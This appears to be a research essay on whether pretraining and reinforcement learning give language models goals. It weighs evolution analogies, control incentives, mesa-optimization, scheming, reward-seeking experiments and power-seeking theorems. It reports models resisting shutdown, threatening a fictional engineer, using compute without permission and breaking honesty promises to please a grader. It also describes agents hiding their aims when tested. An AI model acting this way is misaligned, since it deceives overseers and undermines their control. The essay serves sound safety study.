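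How much information a genome or a network can hold affects what kind of solution natural selection or training is likely to produce. At two bits per base pair, the human genome would fit in less than a gigabyte. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits each, roughly a thousand times as much. A genome has no room for the layout of an animal's territory, so the animal needs a brain that can learn it. A network stores much of what it learns directly in its weights, and has room for thousands of narrow rules like those researchers found in the Othello network.

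Learning during a lifetime is an even larger difference. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope estimates that a brain updating twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. In the same time, selection slightly changes how common some genes are. What most animals learn is lost when they die. Humans pass on part of what they learn through culture, and Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than the genome.

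Pretraining has no inner learning process on the scale of an animal's lifetime learning. A language model does learn from its context, and it loses that learning when the text ends, a little like how an animal's knowledge is lost when it dies. But the weights carry over from one batch to the next, so the main learning process never starts over.

Pretraining also lacks a population. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and those traits affect survival and reproduction. *The selfish machine* reports Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI systems already meet all three, because models from different companies vary, GPT-3 descended from GPT-2, and the market removes the less successful ones. This may describe the industry well, but it concerns competition between finished products. If customers prefer flattering chatbots,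 that competition may make chatbots more flattering, whether or not next-token prediction rewards flattery.

### Selection and reinforcement in numbers

Part of the analogy is exact. Suppose a population contains two types, A and B. Each A leaves two offspring of its own type, and each B leaves one. If $p$ is the share of A and $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the numbers of offspring, the share in the next generation is

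$$p' = \frac{p f_A}{p f_A + (1-p) f_B}$$

This is the replicator equation for two types. If A starts at 10%, its share over the next five generations is 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and 78%.

In a simple example, a single learner chooses between responses A and B at random, in proportion to their learning weights, which start at 10 for A and 90 for B. The reward is 2 for A and 1 for B, and the learner adds it to the learning weight of the response it chose. At first it chooses A one time in ten, so A's learning weight rises by 0.2 on average, or 2%, while B's rises by 0.9, or 1%.

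The change in A's share has the same form in both cases:

$$\Delta p \approx \frac{p(1-p)(f_A - f_B)}{D}$$

For the population, $D$ is the average number of offspring, 1.1, and the equation is exact. For the learner, $D$ is about the total of the two learning weights, 100, so A's share rises by only about 0.0009 on the first trial. The learner's preferences change more slowly as the total grows, and a particular learner may have an unlucky run, but on average its preferences shift in the same way as the population.

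Grzankowski and colleagues describe this link in words and say that it makes their comparison with units of selection more than superficial. One of their examples of a response is a token that a model puts next in a string and then reinforces if the token succeeds. That fits reinforcement learning, but pretraining doesn't reward the network for tokens it chooses.

The two methods can lead to different results. One example is the phrase that continues with "all" six times in ten and "the" the other four. If each correct guess earns 1, "all" has an average payoff of 0.6 and "the" has 0.4. In the population version, the odds in favour of "all" grow by half each generation. Starting from even odds, "all" reaches a 98% share after ten generations and continues towards 100%. A network that assigned "all" a probability of 98% and "the" the rest would have an average loss of 1.64 nats. Minimising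 the loss leads to probabilities of 60% and 40%, with an average loss of 0.67 nats.

Selection can favour accurate probabilities if it acts on whole predictors. Suppose one type of predictor gives "all" and "the" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Let each type's number of offspring be proportional to the probability it gave to the real token. The replicator equation is then equivalent to Bayes' rule, with each type's share of the population corresponding to the probability of a hypothesis. After six cases of "all" and four of "the", the ratio of the better-calibrated type to the other has grown about 22-fold. But this process only selects among existing predictors. Gradient descent changes one network that uses the same weights for every phrase, so results about replicators don't automatically apply to it.

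### What evolution predicts about the goals of AI

The lesson about drives is central to a long argument about AI risk. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* summarises the case that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Evolution optimised people purely for reproduction, they argue, yet people are happy to use condoms, so there is no clear reason to expect training to do any better at giving a language model the goals its developers intend.

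Quintin Pope argued in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) that human evolution is very weak evidence about what goals training gives a model. Evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, through genes that build a brain and the circuits that make some experiences rewarding. Each person then learns their values through experience. Gradient descent, by contrast, acts directly on the network that does the thinking. Pope therefore thinks a person's upbringing is a better guide to AI training. It also provides billions of examples that researchers can still observe, whereas the human species evolved only once.

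One argument is that evolution had almost no chance of making people value genetic fitness, because none of our ancestors had the concept. Selection can act only on differences between individuals, and people could not differ in how much they valued an idea that nobody had. People usually come to value things they can easily form a concept of, such as dogs or their friends.

Pope later added that the ancestral and modern environments are more like two training runs of the same kind of learner on different data than like training followed by deployment, so it isn't surprising that the results differ. A modern person learned to like ice cream by eating it, which makes it misleading to describe this as misbehavior by someone "trained" in the ancestral environment and "deployed" in the modern one.

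One reply is that our ancestors did have concepts close to fitness. They knew what grandchildren were, and wanting many grandchildren would have been a much better stand-in for fitness than the mixture of desires people have. Yet people often put comfort, status and curiosity ahead of having a large family, so the lack of a concept of fitness can't fully explain why they don't pursue it.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that if people had turned out to consciously pursue genetic fitness, we would surely have taken that as a reason to expect AI systems to pursue what training rewards. The fact that people don't must therefore be some evidence against expecting this. The response adds that Pope's picture of separate training runs is not very comforting, because it makes values depend heavily on the details of the data, which developers keep changing.

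The argument from the imagined opposite result is sound, but it shows only that evolution provides some evidence. The disagreement is mainly about how much to infer from one distant case. Pope's 2022 essay gave evolution about 4% of the total weight, compared with 60% for human learning and 36% for everything else. A later edit moved much of the weight to results in machine learning.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes what the case shows, pointing out that human intelligence was a success by evolution's measure because it enormously increased the number of copies of human genes. That is true so far, but it doesn't follow that people want fitness, and Yudkowsky's concern is what a system will do once it has options that its training never included.

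The company Mechanize complains in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could prove wrong. I think this is the most useful criticism. The claim that models will want something other than what we trained them for is compatible with nearly any behaviour unless it comes with a prediction of what they will want instead, and when.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* suggests that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals for a task than like natural selection. A breeder selects for particular traits and may notice when one comes out wrong. This seems a fair comparison for post-training, where developers choose the behaviour they want to reinforce. It fits pretraining less well, because pretraining selects for accurate prediction of all kinds of text, including text its developers dislike.

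Neither human evolution nor human upbringing tells us much about the goals of base models, because in both an individual acts and the consequences shape what it becomes, which doesn't happen in pretraining. Pope's point about concepts applies differently to language models, because their training data includes a great deal about loss functions and next-token prediction. A model could therefore have a concept of its own training objective, whereas no ancestral human had a concept of fitness. That removes one obstacle to valuing the objective, but it isn't evidence that any model values it.

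### Predicting traits from the training task

Biologists also use selection to predict which traits to look for. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again months later, so they should have better spatial memories than scrub jays, which are related but depend much less on buried food. Tests in 1989 confirmed this prediction.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied this method to language models in *Embers of Autoregression*, where "autoregression" means predicting the next word. They started from the fact that models learn to predict internet text and asked what habits this would produce. They predicted that models would be more accurate when the task is common in that text, when the right answer is a likely piece of text, and, to a lesser extent, when the input is likely too. They expected these effects even on tasks with a single right answer, where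 likelihood should not matter.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found all three effects. GPT-4's results included these:

| Task | What differed | Accuracy in the likelier case | Accuracy in the less likely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | How common the variant is | 42% | 23% |
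| Encoding in a simple cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

Shift ciphers replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than a hundred times as common online as a shift of 12, although neither is harder for a person. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13, but with a shift of 12 it gave "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

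The apocalypse sentence is wrong, but it is fluent English, which suggests how the error arose. When a network can't clearly decode the letters, what it has learned about which sentences are likely can determine its answer. People do something similar when they read bad handwriting. This works well for most text and causes errors only when the correct answer is an unlikely sentence. The habit is an adaptation that helped with prediction and persists in a different task, and it is not evidence that the model wants to write likely sentences.

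The models' better performance on common tasks is weaker evidence for the role of prediction, since almost any learner does better at what it has practised more. Their better performance when the correct answer is a likely piece of text is more specific to prediction. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had both been through post-training, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of pretraining. McCoy and colleagues deliberately left instruction tuning out of their analysis and conjectured that it matters less because it is much shorter than pretraining. That assumption is now doubtful, given how much reinforcement learning current models receive.

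The same group later tested o1, an early OpenAI model with extra training in reasoning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), they reported that o1 substantially outperformed earlier models on many of the tests but still did better in likely cases than in unlikely ones. They had expected this might happen because o1's training probably also included next-word prediction.

The accuracy figures are out of date, since a 2026 model can write and run a short program that decodes any shift cipher, but the underlying tendency may remain. A new test would need harder tasks, because likelihood can affect accuracy only where a model makes some mistakes. Running it on base and post-trained versions of the same model would show whether training in reasoning removes the tendency or only makes it harder to detect.

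## Whether a predictor acquires goals of its own

A system scored on its predictions can improve its score by predicting more accurately or by making the world easier to predict. Weather forecasters can only predict more accurately, but a fortune-teller who warns a client about a quarrel with his brother may help to start one. If pretraining rewarded making the world easier to predict, it would tend to produce models that steer what people write.

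### Control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a way to check whether a training set-up rewards a system for influencing something. They draw the set-up as a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with one point for the system's decision and another for its score. In their main example, a system recommends posts and scores a point for every click:

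$$\text{posts} \to \text{user's opinions} \to \text{clicks}$$

Posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and also by changing users' opinions. The second effect is worrying because emotional users' clicks may be easier to predict, so the system could raise its score by showing posts that stir up strong feelings.

Let $U$ be the score, $o$ what the system observes, and $X_d$ the value that some variable $X$ would take if the decision were $d$. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy,

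$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid o]$$

The system has a control incentive on a user's opinions when the expected number of clicks would change if the user saw the usual posts but held the opinions that other posts would have produced. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable $X$ exactly when arrows lead from the decision to $X$ and from $X$ to the score. One remedy is to score the system on the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes. The system may still change people's opinions by accident, but doing so won't raise its score.

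In pretraining, the decision is the set of probabilities that the network gives at one position:

$$\text{prediction} \to \text{loss} \leftarrow \text{next token}$$

Under teacher forcing, the model's predictions have no causal effect on any token in the text, so the model has no incentive to control the text. Computation that prepares for later predictions doesn't create such an incentive either, because it doesn't change the text.

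Pretraining penalises a network for steering towards text that is easier to predict. Suppose that half of the documents with a certain opening continue with a multiplication table, on which the network's loss is 10 nats, and half with gossip, on which its loss is 200. If the network gave the table a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, its average loss at the point where the documents diverge would rise by 0.51 nats. Its loss on the rest of the text would not fall, because each document's continuation is already fixed. If the network were writing the text itself, the same bias would cut its average loss on what followed from 105 nats to 29. Pretraining does not reward that reduction, so gradient descent pushes the probability back to 0.5.

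Training a model on text that a model wrote doesn't necessarily give it an incentive to steer the text, because the text is fixed once it is in the training set. Such an incentive requires two things that reinforcement learning has: a score that depends on tokens the model chose, and a training method that passes credit for the score back to those choices.

There is also a slower loop, in which people publish what language models write and developers collect some of it to train later models. One model's predictions then affect another model's loss, but it's less clear that any training process optimizes for this effect.

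### Predictions that change what they predict

Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a company that builds a machine to predict anything its customers ask about. The machine's published predictions influence events, so the characters argue over whether a machine that only minimises its prediction error would learn to manipulate the world.

Suppose such a machine publishes the probability of a run on a local bank each month. If it publishes less than 50%, depositors stay calm and runs happen 20% of the time. If it publishes 50% or more, depositors panic and runs happen 95% of the time. Two predictions are self-consistent, 20% and 95%. Publishing 20% has an average loss of 0.50 nats, and publishing 95% has an average loss of 0.20 nats, because near-certain runs are easier to predict than occasional ones.

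A machine that starts at 10% and adjusts towards what it observes will settle at 20%. One that starts at 60% will settle at 95% and cause a great many bank runs, but it won't have chosen this, because nothing in its training compares the two outcomes. If the chance of a run $q$ changes smoothly with the published probability $p$, the full effect of $p$ on the expected loss $L$ is

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial p} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial q}\,\frac{dq}{dp}$$

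Ordinary gradient descent treats the outcome as given, so it uses only the first term. The second term is the gain or loss from changing the world.

Now suppose the company runs a copy in each of a hundred towns and regularly replaces the least accurate copies with duplicates of the most accurate. The copies that publish 95% will replace the others, although no single copy has learned anything new.

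Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this difference between learning methods in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if a learner would not come to act on it even with unlimited capacity and training. In their simplest test, the learner predicts two random numbers each round, both with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss in the current round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current round's expected loss and removes the other number's variance from the next round's loss.

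Ordinary gradient descent passed the test by predicting honestly, but it often failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This method runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It compares learners by their loss in the last round of each period, so it favours those whose earlier predictions made that round easy. In a simulated news recommender, adding population-based training also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

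Krueger's group also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

Companies that build language models also run an outer process when they compare training runs and keep the best. As long as they compare the runs on a fixed body of text, a model can't gain by influencing that text. Comparing finished chatbots by how many users return the following month is much closer to Krueger's failing case.

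### Learned optimisation

A training set-up that does not reward steering might still produce a model with goals, as a by-product of something it does reward. The best-known version of this worry comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors. Gradient descent might find low-loss weights that make the network itself run a search, considering several options and picking the one that scores best by a criterion represented inside the network. Hubinger and his co-authors call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its criterion the mesa-objective.

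Training might favour a network like this because one search procedure and one criterion can replace thousands of separate rules and handle situations the rules never covered. But search takes many steps, and a transformer has only a fixed number of layers to produce each token.

The internal criterion can differ from the training loss as long as it leads to low loss on the training data. For example, a network might pick whichever next word makes the sentence most grammatical, which would work well on edited prose but badly on transcripts of toddlers' speech.

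Searching over possible next words is very different from having a goal about the world. The most worrying case in the 2019 paper is a model that has an aim extending beyond the current training example and understands that training could change that aim. Such a model would pursue good training performance as an instrumental goal in the full sense, to keep gradient descent from changing its aim, and might behave differently once it no longer expected to be modified.

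### What a pretrained model might be

We can't tell from low loss alone whether pretraining has produced something like this. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists about ten things that a capable pretrained model might be. The table gives six of them, each with a situation in which it should behave distinctively.

| What the model might be | What guides its predictions | Where it should stand out |
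|---|---|---|
| A loose collection of heuristics | Many rules that each work in some contexts | Errors in rare contexts, with no common direction |
| A model of token transitions | Which tokens tend to follow which | Errors when familiar wording describes an unfamiliar situation |
| A predictive model of the world | An estimate of the situation behind the text | Good predictions in unfamiliar situations |
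| An agent minimising its loss | The accuracy of its predictions, as an aim | Interest in anything that would change its measured loss |
| An agent maximising long-run accuracy | The accuracy of all its future predictions | A preference for predictable continuations when it writes |
| A deceptive agent seeking power | Accuracy as a means to something else | Worse predictions when these would serve its aim |

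These possibilities overlap. The Othello network apparently used many local rules that together maintained a usable representation of the board. Hubinger and colleagues add that any version of the heuristics account must allow for mechanisms at least as complex as induction heads, the attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

In their own analysis, they assume that the third description fits. They compare the collection of training text to a camera pointed at the world, because a good predictor has to model both the world and how parts of it end up on the internet and in the training set. They also assume that the predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as possible and never chooses an early output to make later ones easier to predict. Such a system would not try to turn the world into a supercomputer for making better predictions, though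 it might describe doing so if it were predicting the words of an agent that would.

### Simplicity and counting

Hubinger and colleagues argue for the assumption of myopia on grounds of simplicity. Predicting the next observation is a simple objective, so they think training is more likely to produce a model that really has this objective than one that has, say, a complicated human value.

The argument also seems to count against hidden aims. A model that predicts well because this serves a distant aim has to represent the aim and repeatedly work out that accurate prediction serves it. A plain predictor skips those steps and gets the same loss. But the steps might take little extra computation in a large network that has already learned to reason about what people want and how they get it, because such reasoning helps to predict people.

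A goal that is simple to describe is not necessarily simple to implement in a network's weights. "Predict the next token accurately" is a short phrase in English, but a network can do it without representing accuracy, just as a thermometer works without a concept of temperature. If simplicity determines whether a predictor acquires goals, it favours a predictor with no goals over one whose goal is to predict.

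A more worrying argument, which Joe Carlsmith examined at length in a 2023 report on scheming AI, is based on counting goals. Only a few goals amount to wanting what training rewards, but a huge number of others would give a capable model a reason to perform well during training. If training picked at random among the goals that lead to good performance, it would probably pick one of those others.

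Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove neural networks can't generalise. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both, yet trained networks usually do well on new data, so gradient descent evidently doesn't pick at random from the functions that fit the training data. A defender can answer that the count should weight each possibility by how easily training finds it. That's fair, but the answer then depends on those weights, and the count adds little to the argument from simplicity.

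The counting argument covers only models that have goals, so applying it to base models first requires a reason to expect that a text predictor will have goals. Training on long tasks in a changing environment might provide that reason, but training to predict fixed text provides much less of one.

### Characters with goals

Goals appear in the text that base models write, as in the story of the ambitious politician, but it isn't obvious whose goals they are. In the influential 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that they belong to the characters, which janus calls simulacra. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which have no goals even though they govern people who do.

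Early writers on AI alignment had no language models to study. According to an Astral Codex Ten essay on janus's idea that language models are simulators, they speculated about motivational systems such as an agent with a built-in goal. A simulator can produce an agent, an adviser or a fool, depending on the text it is continuing.

When a language model is trained on the record of a chess game between two beginners, the loss rewards it for predicting their blunders. A system that wanted to win would instead play strong moves for whichever side it was on.

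Hubinger and colleagues accept much of this picture but doubt that a capable model could simulate only one writer at a time. What people write depends on their surroundings, so the model has to represent those too, probably in more detail near the writer. They also argue that such a model could still be dangerous. If a prompt suggests that a dangerous AI wrote the text, an accurate model predicts what that AI would have written, so a user who follows the model's advice is following advice the dangerous AI would have given.

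Post-training adds a more lasting character. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, models learn to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Talking to a chatbot is therefore something like talking to a character in a story the model is writing. Marks and colleagues conclude that it makes sense to reason about the Assistant's psychology in human terms, and that developers should include good examples of AI characters in the training data.

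On this account, pretraining can give a model instrumental goals without rewarding it for having them. Human writing is full of characters who want something and look for ways to get it, and a model that can continue their stories can produce the same pattern. This may also be one source of the self-preservation researchers have observed in chatbots.

If a goal belongs to the Assistant character, it should change when the character changes, whereas a goal that belongs to the network should survive. Either kind of goal could cause harm, since a character with access to a company's computers can delete files as effectively as anything else.

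### Telling a character's goals from the model's own

Researchers could test for that difference by having one base model continue texts by a judge, a burglar and a cookery writer, and checking whether its continuations all favour some common outcome. The simulator view predicts that each continuation will favour what its own writer wants. Human writers also share tendencies, and many like happy endings, for example. A common outcome would therefore suggest that the model has an aim of its own only if the tendency towards it went beyond what is found in comparable human text.

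The choice between continuing with the multiplication table and continuing with the gossip provides a test for one particular goal, long-run accuracy. When generating text, a plain predictor should choose each continuation as often as it occurs in real text, while an agent that cared about its later predictions should favor the continuation that is easier to predict. Base models do have a habit that looks like this. In 2019, Ari Holtzman and colleagues described how language models fall into repeating the same sentence, which is extremely easy to predict, especially when software always picks the likeliest token.

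A more ordinary explanation is that, in real text, a sentence that has appeared three times in a row is quite likely to appear a fourth time, so one accidental repetition can lead to more. It would therefore be more useful to measure forks that occur before any repetition begins.

Neither experiment would catch a model that hid its aim and predicted accurately whenever it might be under test. Detecting such a model would require examining its activations, or changing what it believes about its situation without it realising it is being tested. Researchers have tried the second approach on models in reinforcement learning.

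### Reinforcement learning and the grader

Reinforcement learning supplies the arrows that pretraining lacks:

$$\text{tokens} \to \text{later steps} \to \text{result} \to \text{reward}$$

The model now has an incentive to control everything through which its tokens affect the reward. If software or another model assigns the grade, that can include the grader's assessment of the work.

A system can exploit its reward without representing it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-hacking, getting reward through actions the designers did not intend, from reward-seeking, reasoning about what would be rewarded and acting on the answer. A well-known program in a boat-racing game hacked its reward by going in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of reward. A model that considers cheating on a coding test and decides against it because the grader would notice is seeking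 reward without hacking it. Only reward-seeking involves a goal in the sense of an outcome that the model represents.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking in checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

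| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. It is more informative than the separate rates because, at the earlier checkpoint, training on either set of documents made broken promises much rarer. Højmark and colleagues suspect that merely training on so much text about honesty had an effect.

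They found a weaker version of the same trend in trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Over 14 coding evaluations, when the documents said that the grader liked one style and users or developers liked the opposite, later checkpoints leaned further towards the grader's preference. Preferences changed little across checkpoints when the documents described a disagreement between two other parties, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

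This experiment is similar to the test that distinguished the person saving for retirement from the squirrel. The researchers changed what the model believed about the link between an action and an outcome, and the later checkpoint largely stopped taking the action when it no longer helped. This is better evidence of a goal than any base-model experiment described so far.

Højmark and colleagues do not show whether the grader's approval is a final or an instrumental goal. A model might pursue approval for its own sake, or to avoid modification and protect some other aim, and they deliberately count both as reward-seeking. They also did not test a base model. The idea of a grader may well come from pretraining text, but its influence grew during reinforcement learning.

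*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and its training differ from o3 and its training in many ways, so this doesn't undermine the finding about o3, but it does count against the idea that any reinforcement learning will produce a reward-seeker.

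One explanation for the difference could be how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which every attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. Training strengthens a trick that works on one kind of task only through practice on that kind, but it strengthens the habit of asking what the grader will check through practice on every kind. With enough kinds of task, the habit can become more common than the tricks even if it was very rare at first.

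The conclusion depends on assumptions that favour it. Reasoning about reward has to help on average and carry over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way does not help attempts that involve reasoning about reward, which its author calls probably unrealistic. One reader objected that the toy model does not count the extra reasoning as a disadvantage. If a model needs the ordinary skill anyway, thinking about the grader may not help enough to justify the extra reasoning.

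Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on real training runs. The aim is to identify which pressures spread a bad trait, so that developers can change those pressures instead of penalising the behaviour after it appears.

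The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an idea of how predictable these changes can be. Its authors looked at behaviours related to alignment in a model just before reinforcement learning. How common a behaviour was at that point helped to predict how common it would be afterwards, but the frequency could change dramatically. They predicted the changes better by combining the starting frequency with the advantage that the behaviour had under the reward, using the replicator equation. For the reward itself they used

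$$\frac{dR}{dt} = c\,\sigma_R$$

where $R$ is the average reward, $\sigma_R$ is the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task, and $c$ is a constant. After they fitted $c$ on a single run, the predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the real ones across 318 runs.

The replicator equation also suggests how much a trait's rarity after pretraining would protect against it. Suppose that thinking about the grader raises the success rate from 50% to 60%. The odds of this habit then grow by a fifth in each round of selection. If it starts in 1% of attempts, it reaches half of them after about 25 rounds. If it starts in one attempt in 10,000, it takes about 51 rounds. Making the habit a hundred times rarer therefore only doubles the delay, though reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a habit that never appears.

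## Where self-preservation and resource-seeking in models come from

Self-preservation has caused the most alarm of the habits that pretraining might leave for reinforcement learning to strengthen. In tests since 2025, some models have interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut them down, and some have threatened a fictional engineer who planned to replace them. Others have used computing budgets without permission. At least four explanations fit this behaviour, and they differ widely in how large a role pretraining plays.

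### Four explanations

One explanation is that models imitate their training text, which contains many people who want to stay alive and many fictional machines that resist being switched off. A model given a similar scene may continue it the same way. On the simulator and persona views, the aim would then belong to the character the model is portraying.

Another source of self-preservation and resource-seeking is means-end reasoning about an assigned task. A model that has ten problems to solve and learns that its machine will shut down after the third could work out that it has to stay on to finish, even if it had no interest in survival for its own sake.

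Post-training might instead add a drive for self-preservation. If models earn more reward by persisting through obstacles, that persistence might generalize into a tendency to stay in operation. Or a model that resists shutdown may simply be misreading its instructions. When a user asks for ten answers and a later message announces a shutdown, it isn't obvious whether the model should finish the answers or allow the shutdown, and it may guess wrong.

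| Explanation | In base models | When the behaviour no longer helps with the task | When the instructions become clearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Present, and varies with the training text | Continues if the scene still resembles the stories | Depends on what the character would do |
| Means-end reasoning about a task | Present only where the model takes on a task | Stops | Stops if allowing shutdown clearly outranks the task |
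| A drive from post-training | Weak or absent | Continues | Weakens, but may not stop |
| Misread instructions | Hard to test, as base models follow instructions poorly | Stops, because nothing conflicts any more | Stops |

These causes can also combine. Pretraining could teach a model means-end reasoning, and post-training could then teach it to treat a request as work it must finish.

### Why most reward functions favour staying on

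Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of Omohundro and Bostrom's convergence argument into mathematics. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function $R$ gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$. If $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total that an optimal policy collects from state $s$, the power of that state is

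$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

This is roughly how well the agent could do from $s$, averaged over many possible goals. Subtracting $R(s)$ excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose a robot can switch itself off for good, or enter a corridor and then settle permanently in one of three rooms. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. The off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single random reward. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random rewards. If only the long run matters, switching off is optimal when the off state has the highest reward of the four final states, which happens one time in four.

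The result doesn't depend on rewards being random. If a reward function gives 3 to the off state and 0, 1 and 2 to the rooms, switching off is best, but swapping the off state's reward with any room's makes staying on best. Staying on is best in 18 of the 24 ways to assign these four numbers. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If one action leads to a set of long-run options that contains a relabelled copy of another action's set, then, under certain conditions, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so agents that maximise their average reward tend to avoid it.

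An optimal agent doesn't always seek power. In a small example from "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 but is optimal for only a third of reward functions, while the alternative leads to a state with a power of 2/3 and is optimal for the rest. The paper also cautions that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than arbitrary ones.

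Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with retargetability, which is roughly the ability to be redirected towards other outcomes by changing some setting of the decision-maker. Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers an agent that first faces the option of shutdown after training. Since the agent received no reward for shutdown in training, many reward functions fit its training equally well. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can revisit gives a function that still fits but favours staying on.

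### The case against counting reward functions

One of Thorstad's three objections to Turner's argument is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, which the argument for catastrophe requires. Power in Turner's sense is the ability to achieve goals, and an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

His second objection is that the result depends on how the states are counted. Thorstad replaces the robot's off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the robot can move among but never leave. With nine such states and three rooms, the highest reward falls in Dreamland three times in four, so most reward functions now favour going there. If the theorem predicts behaviour, developers could make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead see these states as much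 the same as being off, the number of states was a poor guide to its behaviour in the first place.

Thorstad objects that we learn little about an agent's likely values by rearranging them. He values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her. Swapping those values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one, and adding blackmail and murder to his options wouldn't make that more likely. Similarly, an agent that learned its values from reasonable training might not easily have ended up with the rearranged ones.

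The last two objections are convincing. Each possible goal should be weighted by how likely training is to produce it, as when counting the goals a schemer might have. But these objections don't refute Omohundro's simpler argument that an agent with an unfinished task has a reason to avoid being shut down, regardless of what other reward functions would favour. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also argues that there is some truth in the idea of convergent power-seeking, but accepts that in many situations no useful notion of power ranks the agent's options. Tarsney thinks the idea is more likely to predict behaviour when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power.

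### Why the theorems do not cover a text predictor

One action can bring more power than another only if the two lead to different states. Under teacher forcing, the model is given the next piece of real text regardless of what it predicts, so in Turner's terms all of its actions are equivalent and none is power-seeking. The closest thing to shutdown in pretraining is the end-of-document marker. A model that preferred to continue would give that marker too low a probability, and the loss would penalise it.

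A theorem about optimal policies doesn't apply when a base model generates text, because pretraining hasn't optimised the model's tokens for any reward that depends on their results. The theorem fits better when someone gives a post-trained model a task and tools. A new prompt can redirect such a model towards a new aim, which resembles Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability but doesn't prove that their formal condition holds. The theorems don't settle whether base models seek self-preservation, and any that appears must come from something else, such as the training text.

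### Varying the text

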